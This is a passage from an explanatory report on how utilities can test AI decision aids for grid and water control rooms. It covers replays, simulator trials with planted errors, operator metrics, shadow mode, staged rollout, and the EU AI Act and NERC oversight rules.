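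### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the software version and network tested. Kok and colleagues argue that a single test can't establish that a machine-learning forecast is reliable, because engineers retrain the model and its inputs keep changing. A new solar farm, for example, changes the load at nearby points. Wind speeds above any in the training data could mean record output, or none at all, since wind farms shut down in storms. Correcting a meter that always read 5% low may worsen the forecasts of a model that learned from its readings.

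Replays take little effort to repeat, so a utility can run one after every change to the model, the threshold, the sensors or the network. It should compare the old and new versions event by event, since a better total can hide new misses. Suppose the old version caught 190 of 200 events and the new one catches 192. The new version might catch eight events that the old one missed, but miss six that the old one caught. If all six are pump failures in the east of the network, operators there will be relying on the adviser to catch failures it now misses.

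Records also go out of date when the network changes. After a grid company builds a new line, engineers can add it to the simulator and recalculate past flows, but the recalculated records will share the simulator's weaknesses. For the first few months, it may be safer to mark that part of the grid as poorly covered.

Developers who see the same 200 events after every update will gradually tune the software to them. The utility can prevent this by keeping some events secret, or by having an outside body hold them. According to Kok and colleagues, the EU's AI Act may require independent validation of software used to operate the grid. But the European technical standard on accuracy and robustness is still under development, according to a guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency.

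### The missing operator

Replaying records through the adviser can help estimate how likely a warning is to be right and how much time it leaves to respond. It can't help estimate how likely an operator is to act on the warning, because the operators in the records never saw the adviser's messages. Tests with simulated faults have the same limitation unless a person is operating the simulator.

This gap can reverse the choice between two versions of an aid. Suppose the first catches 95% of problems with three false warnings a shift, and the second catches 80% with one false warning every two shifts. If missing a problem is serious, the first looks better in the replay. But if operators acted on 60% of the first version's correct warnings and 90% of the second's, they would act on 57% of problems with the first and 72% with the second. Both response rates are invented, and the real ones can't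 be measured from old data, however much of it there is.

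## Trials with operators before and during introduction

A utility has to test a decision aid with operators to find out how they respond to it. The utility can start on a training simulator, where closing the wrong valve doesn't interrupt anyone's water supply, and then continue in the control room.

### A trial on the simulator

Trial participants should be the operators who will use the aid. The formaldehyde plant experiments mostly used students, who had no working habits to rely on.

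Each operator should work some sessions with the aid and some without it, because operators differ so much in skill that comparing separate groups would take far more people. Operators would remember the location of a pipe burst they had already dealt with, so trainers write scenarios in matched pairs, such as a burst in the north district and an equally hard one in the east. Half the operators get the aid for the north burst and the other half for the east burst. Half should also start with the aid and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

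Some sessions simulate a quiet shift and others a busy one, with an alarm flood and a phone call from the fire service. Four sessions per operator are enough to cover each kind of shift with and without the aid.

A good aid will make few mistakes in that time, so trainers have to plant some:

| What happens in the simulator | What the aid does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A pipe bursts, and valve 12 would isolate it | Recommends valve 12 | The operator rejects the advice and does something worse |
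| A pipe bursts, and only valve 14 would isolate it | Recommends valve 12 | The operator closes valve 12 |
| A pipe bursts | Stays silent | The operator doesn't find the burst in time |
| Demand rises on a hot evening | Warns of a burst | The operator cuts off supply or sends a crew |

The planted mistakes should be ones the aid could really make. Misses and false warnings from the replay are a good source.

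The sessions without the aid are needed to estimate how many of these failures the aid caused. If 12 of 20 operators close valve 12 after the wrong recommendation, and 4 of 20 close it without advice, the recommendation accounts for only about eight of the 12 closures.

An operator who catches one planted mistake will be suspicious for the rest of the day. The response to the first mistake is therefore the most informative, and trainers should analyse it separately. The first mistake should come after a long run of good advice, as it would in service, and different operators should see different kinds of mistake first. Afterwards, trainers need to tell the operators which mistakes were planted. Otherwise they will go back to work with a false idea of how often the aid is wrong.

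### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what a utility needs to know:

- *Problem solved* is the share of problems that operators bring under control before a deadline, such as the moment a vessel reaches its shutdown level.
- *Time* runs from the start of the fault to the first action that helps, not to the first action of any kind.
- *Wrong advice followed* is the share of wrong recommendations that operators carry out.
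- *Good advice rejected* is the share of right recommendations that operators replace with something worse. Closing a different valve that isolates the burst equally well doesn't count.
- *Situation awareness* is a score for operators' answers to a trainer's questions during the session.
- *Workload* usually comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance.

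Average solution times can mislead when some operators never solve the problem. Suppose all ten operators solve it with the aid, in an average of 12 minutes, but only six solve it without the aid, in an average of eight minutes. The aid appears to slow people down, even though four more operators solved the problem with it. The share of operators who solve the problem by the deadline is a better comparison.

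The overall success rate can mislead too, because the trial contains far more mistakes than the aid would make in service. In this invented result, operators solve 95% of problems when the aid is right, 50% when it is wrong and 80% without it. If the aid is wrong in half the trial's cases, operators using it solve 72.5%, and it seems to do harm. If it is right 95% of the time in service, they would solve about 93%. With r for the share of cases in which the aid is right, it helps when

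95r + 50(1 − r) > 80

which means that r must exceed two-thirds. A utility should make this correction separately for each type of fault, since an aid that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only half the time about contamination.

### Awareness and display use at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, trains grid operators in a simulated control room. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes how the laboratory measured situation awareness during training with four utilities. The trainer stopped periodically to ask questions at three levels. Operators had to say what had changed, describe the state of the grid and list its critical issues in order of priority, and predict how conditions would develop during the day. The trainer rated their answers from 1 (incomplete awareness)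 to 5 (complete awareness).

The main finding was that awareness alone didn't capture how the operators thought. Fallon called them "action oriented". They also commented on operating limits, plans, and what could alter a plan, such as a neighbouring company offering a line that would speed up the restoration of power. Anyone running a trial of an AI aid should therefore also ask operators what they would do next and what they would do if that failed, because an operator who has just accepted a recommendation might describe the grid perfectly but have no second plan.

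Alarm management also came up as a problem during the training, made worse by staff rotating between stations. The proposed remedies were uniform terminology and help files linked to the alarms. Both are cheaper than an AI aid, and a utility might try them first.

In a new course that teaches operators critical thinking in 12 hours, the laboratory plans to log which displays they open after an event, such as the loss of a generator. It compares the list with the best sequence, using two scores:

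content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

order accuracy = L / K

TP is the number of displays that appear in both lists, FP is the number of extra displays the operator opened, and FN is the number the operator left out. K is the number of displays in common, and L is the length of the longest series of displays that appears in the same order in both lists, ignoring any displays in between.

Suppose the best sequence is the alarm summary, the grid diagram, the generation display and the voltage display. An operator opens the grid diagram, the alarm summary, the voltage display and a weather map. Three displays match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Only two of the three matching displays are in the right order, so order accuracy is 2/3, or 67%.

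These scores could reveal an operator who reads a recommendation and acts without opening anything else, which neither an approval log nor a questionnaire would show. But an operator can open a display without reading it. The best sequence also changes once operators have an aid. If the warning already contains the voltage, skipping the voltage display saves time, but scoring against the old sequence would count this as an omission. Experienced operators should write a separate sequence for work with the aid, including the displays that could show the aid to be wrong.

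Few of these methods have been used much with AI advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), also from the laboratory, presents a way to measure operators' trust and workload when software recommends how to prepare for grid failures, but it discusses only one pilot participant's experience.

### TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions

TenneT's 2025 evaluation is more substantial and involved real users. Viebahn and colleagues held a control-room session with each of the eight senior operators who use GridOptions. They gave each operator 11 small tasks and recorded whether the operator completed each task alone, completed it with help or failed. Three of the operators then did some larger tasks freely and filled in questionnaires.

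| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Those last two matter more than an average would show, because an operator on a night shift has no researcher to ask. TenneT could deal with this through training or clearer drawings.

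The workload and usability scores are weak evidence. The researchers picked two of the three operators because they had done excellently on the small tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the results. The third had done less well and gave similar answers. Still, a workload score of zero mostly suggests that the tasks were too easy to strain anyone. A later version of the tool couldn't score lower, so the measure can't show whether TenneT has improved it. The scores also don't show that GridOptions makes planning easier or better than before, because the researchers ran no sessions without it.

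The operators had little experience of AI, were neutral about relying on it and were positive about its potential. Whether their trust score of 69.2 for GridOptions was too high or too low depends on how often its plans are wrong and whether the operators notice.

The evaluation couldn't answer that, because it included no cases in which the AI gave a poorer solution. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this, and add that results could differ in a more stressful situation. Operators used the tool almost exactly as its designers expected, except that they sometimes skipped the last two steps, opening the substation drawing and reading which switches to move, because they already knew the switching actions. This is sensible for a familiar plan, but it could also mean that errors go unchecked. A test using a plan with one wrong switch would show whether operators still catch the error.

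### What eight operators can show

Even a perfect result from eight people leaves a lot of room for failure. By the same formula as for missed events, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (a one-sided 95% bound). Results from three operators are worth still less:

| Operators, none failing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

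TenneT tested everyone who uses the tool, so it knows how its present users did on those 11 tasks. The bound applies to results it does not yet have, such as how similar operators will do when they join the team.

Most control rooms don't have 59 operators to take part in a trial. Slides from a webinar by NASPI (2021), a North American group that works on grid measurements, describe a typical team as three to five dispatchers on a 12-hour shift. With five such teams, a company would have 15 to 25 dispatchers.

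Giving each operator more cases helps less than it seems to, because some people check everything and others hardly check at all. If eight operators each handle ten wrong recommendations and follow none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.7% only if the 80 cases are independent. If each operator's checking habit decides the result, the utility has tested only eight habits, and up to 31% of operators could have the habit of hardly checking.

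Utilities with similar tools can run the same scenarios and pool the results. A small trial is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If three of eight operators close the wrong valve, that is reason enough to redesign the message without testing a larger sample.

### Shadow mode

After simulator trials, the adviser runs on live data in *shadow mode*, in which operators do not see its output. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with seven partner agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025). Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, including SCADA. The agencies advise starting on infrastructure built for testing, then moving to more realistic systems that are not in service, and using the live system only after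 enough testing on both.

Shadow mode exposes problems that a replay can miss, such as data that arrive late or a communication link that drops out in storms. It also shows how operators manage without the adviser, including how often they notice a burst before it does.

Three months of shadow mode is too short to measure the miss rate reliably. A water company with 40 bursts a year would have about ten in that time, and an adviser that misses 15% of bursts would still have a one-in-five chance of catching all ten. The false-warning rate is easier to measure, because 0.6 false warnings per shift adds up to about 110 in three months.

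Shadow mode can't show how operators will change their behaviour once they see the messages. Suppose the adviser catches 85% of bursts and operators catch 80% on their own. If operators act on every correct warning and still catch 80% of the bursts that the adviser misses, 3% of all bursts will go undetected, which is the rate we would predict from the shadow results. But if operators come to rely on the adviser's silence and catch just 40% of the bursts it misses, 9% will go undetected.

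The engineers who watch the output also need a rule for serious warnings. If the adviser predicts a blackout in 20 minutes and nobody in the control room has noticed, the engineers should telephone the operators and leave that case out of the statistics on what operators catch on their own.

### From a few operators to all of them

The utility can then show the output to a few operators, ideally starting with warnings and adding recommendations later. Volunteers tend to like new tools, so the group should include some sceptics. In a room of three to five people, everyone will hear about a warning on one desk, which spoils a comparison between desks. Switching the display on and off in alternate weeks gives a cleaner comparison, as long as operators always know whether it is on.

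Operators need training before they start using a decision aid. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has outlined a course in which people without a technical background sort examples from a tool's training data: typical cases, close neighbours and false positives. For a burst detector, these might be a real burst, a fire crew at a hydrant and a hot evening. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend teaching staff how to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, and what to do when the output is invalid.

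Managers should fix the conditions for each step in writing before it begins. After a year of work and expense, everyone involved will be able to find a reason why a bad month didn't count. For the burst detector, the conditions might be:

| Stage | Conditions for advancing | Reasons to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, three months | At most 130 false warnings; an explanation for every miss; every loss of data appears on the coverage display | The adviser misses a type of burst it caught in the replay |
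| Six operators, six months | Operators respond in time to at least 80% of correct warnings; at most one of the six follows a planted wrong recommendation in the simulator | More than 30 false warnings in two weeks; a wrong recommendation leads to a harmful action |
| All operators | Use continues only if yearly simulator tests, with and without the adviser, show no decline | As above, or operators do worse without the adviser than they did before its introduction |

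A limit of 30 false warnings in two weeks allows for chance variation. At an average of 0.6 per shift, the 28 shifts would produce about 17, and more than 30 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Misses are too rare for such a limit, so each one should be investigated, and the function should be suspended after a serious miss until engineers understand why it happened.

If the adviser's recommendations cause trouble, the utility can turn them off and keep the warnings. The shift supervisor should be able to do this immediately, without asking the vendor. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise specifying in the contract when the owner can disable AI features. They also recommend setting performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI systems.

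Returning to work without the adviser is safe only if operators can still do the job themselves. The two agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A utility could schedule a few shifts a month without the adviser, preferably quiet ones, and announce each of them so that nobody takes its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

### What the EU AI Act requires

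The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is binding, but its main duties for this kind of system have not started. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a "safety component" in managing the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Refineries and chemical works are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but an AI adviser there could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. Those duties start on 2 August 2028.

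The same regulation changed the definition of a safety component. A decision aid now counts as one if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. A system meant only to assist users or improve performance has no safety function, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it is still high-risk if its failure creates health or safety risks.

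The Commission's draft examples don't make the line much clearer. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page sorts control-room systems like this:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for the operator to check | No |
| Warns the grid control centre of a predicted outage | No |
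| Assists with recommendations by predicting energy consumption | No |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |

The first two rows could easily describe the same software. The Commission's argument for exempting outage warnings is also incomplete. The Commission points out that wrongly predicting an outage doesn't cause one, which is true of a false warning if the operator checks it. But the argument doesn't cover cases where the system fails to predict an outage and operators have learned to trust its silence. FirstEnergy's operators were relying on that kind of silence in 2003.

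The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines* (2026) on high-risk classification, which give these examples, state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also dates from May, before the definition changed. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, interprets the definition as "a narrow gateway" into the high-risk class. A utility whose AI adviser warns about grid stability or drinking water would still be wise to prepare for the duties, since most of them require evidence the utility should want anyway.

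Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider, usually the vendor, must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits and monitor its operation. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, those people must also be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias). Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for this unevenly between the provider and the deployer, here the utility. This is a practical problem because the vendor designs the message, but the utility decides staffing, training and how busy the operator is. Awareness is also not enough, because an operator who knows about automation bias may still approve a recommendation to operate the wrong valve on a night shift, and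 only a trial with planted mistakes would reveal this.

Systems on the market before the duties begin are exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. An adviser that engineers regularly retrain and extend may soon lose that exemption.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not a system is high-risk. Since July, the Act has no longer required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and it states that they need not guarantee any particular level for an individual.

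### NERC's rules and the agencies' advice

In North America, NERC's binding standards cover some of this subject. For example, they require that operators be notified when the alarm processor fails. NERC's guidance on AI in control rooms is only advisory. It warns that operators may drift from verifying recommendations to approving them, but it doesn't require grid companies to measure whether they do.

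The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is also advisory, and it addresses owners of critical infrastructure generally, including process plants. Much of it concerns cybersecurity, but several points apply directly to decision aids. Owners should know under what conditions the system fails and how its false positives compare with the base rate of real events. They should log its inputs and outputs, and keep a person in the loop for critical actions. In the agencies' example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, erroneous alarms must be rare, give context and remain actionable. The agencies set numerical targets in this example for downtime and maintenance costs but not for erroneous alarms, so a utility that adopts it has to decide how many are acceptable.

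The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Using an assistant only to explain a procedure or report a simulator's result is consistent with that advice, provided the operator still makes the decision.
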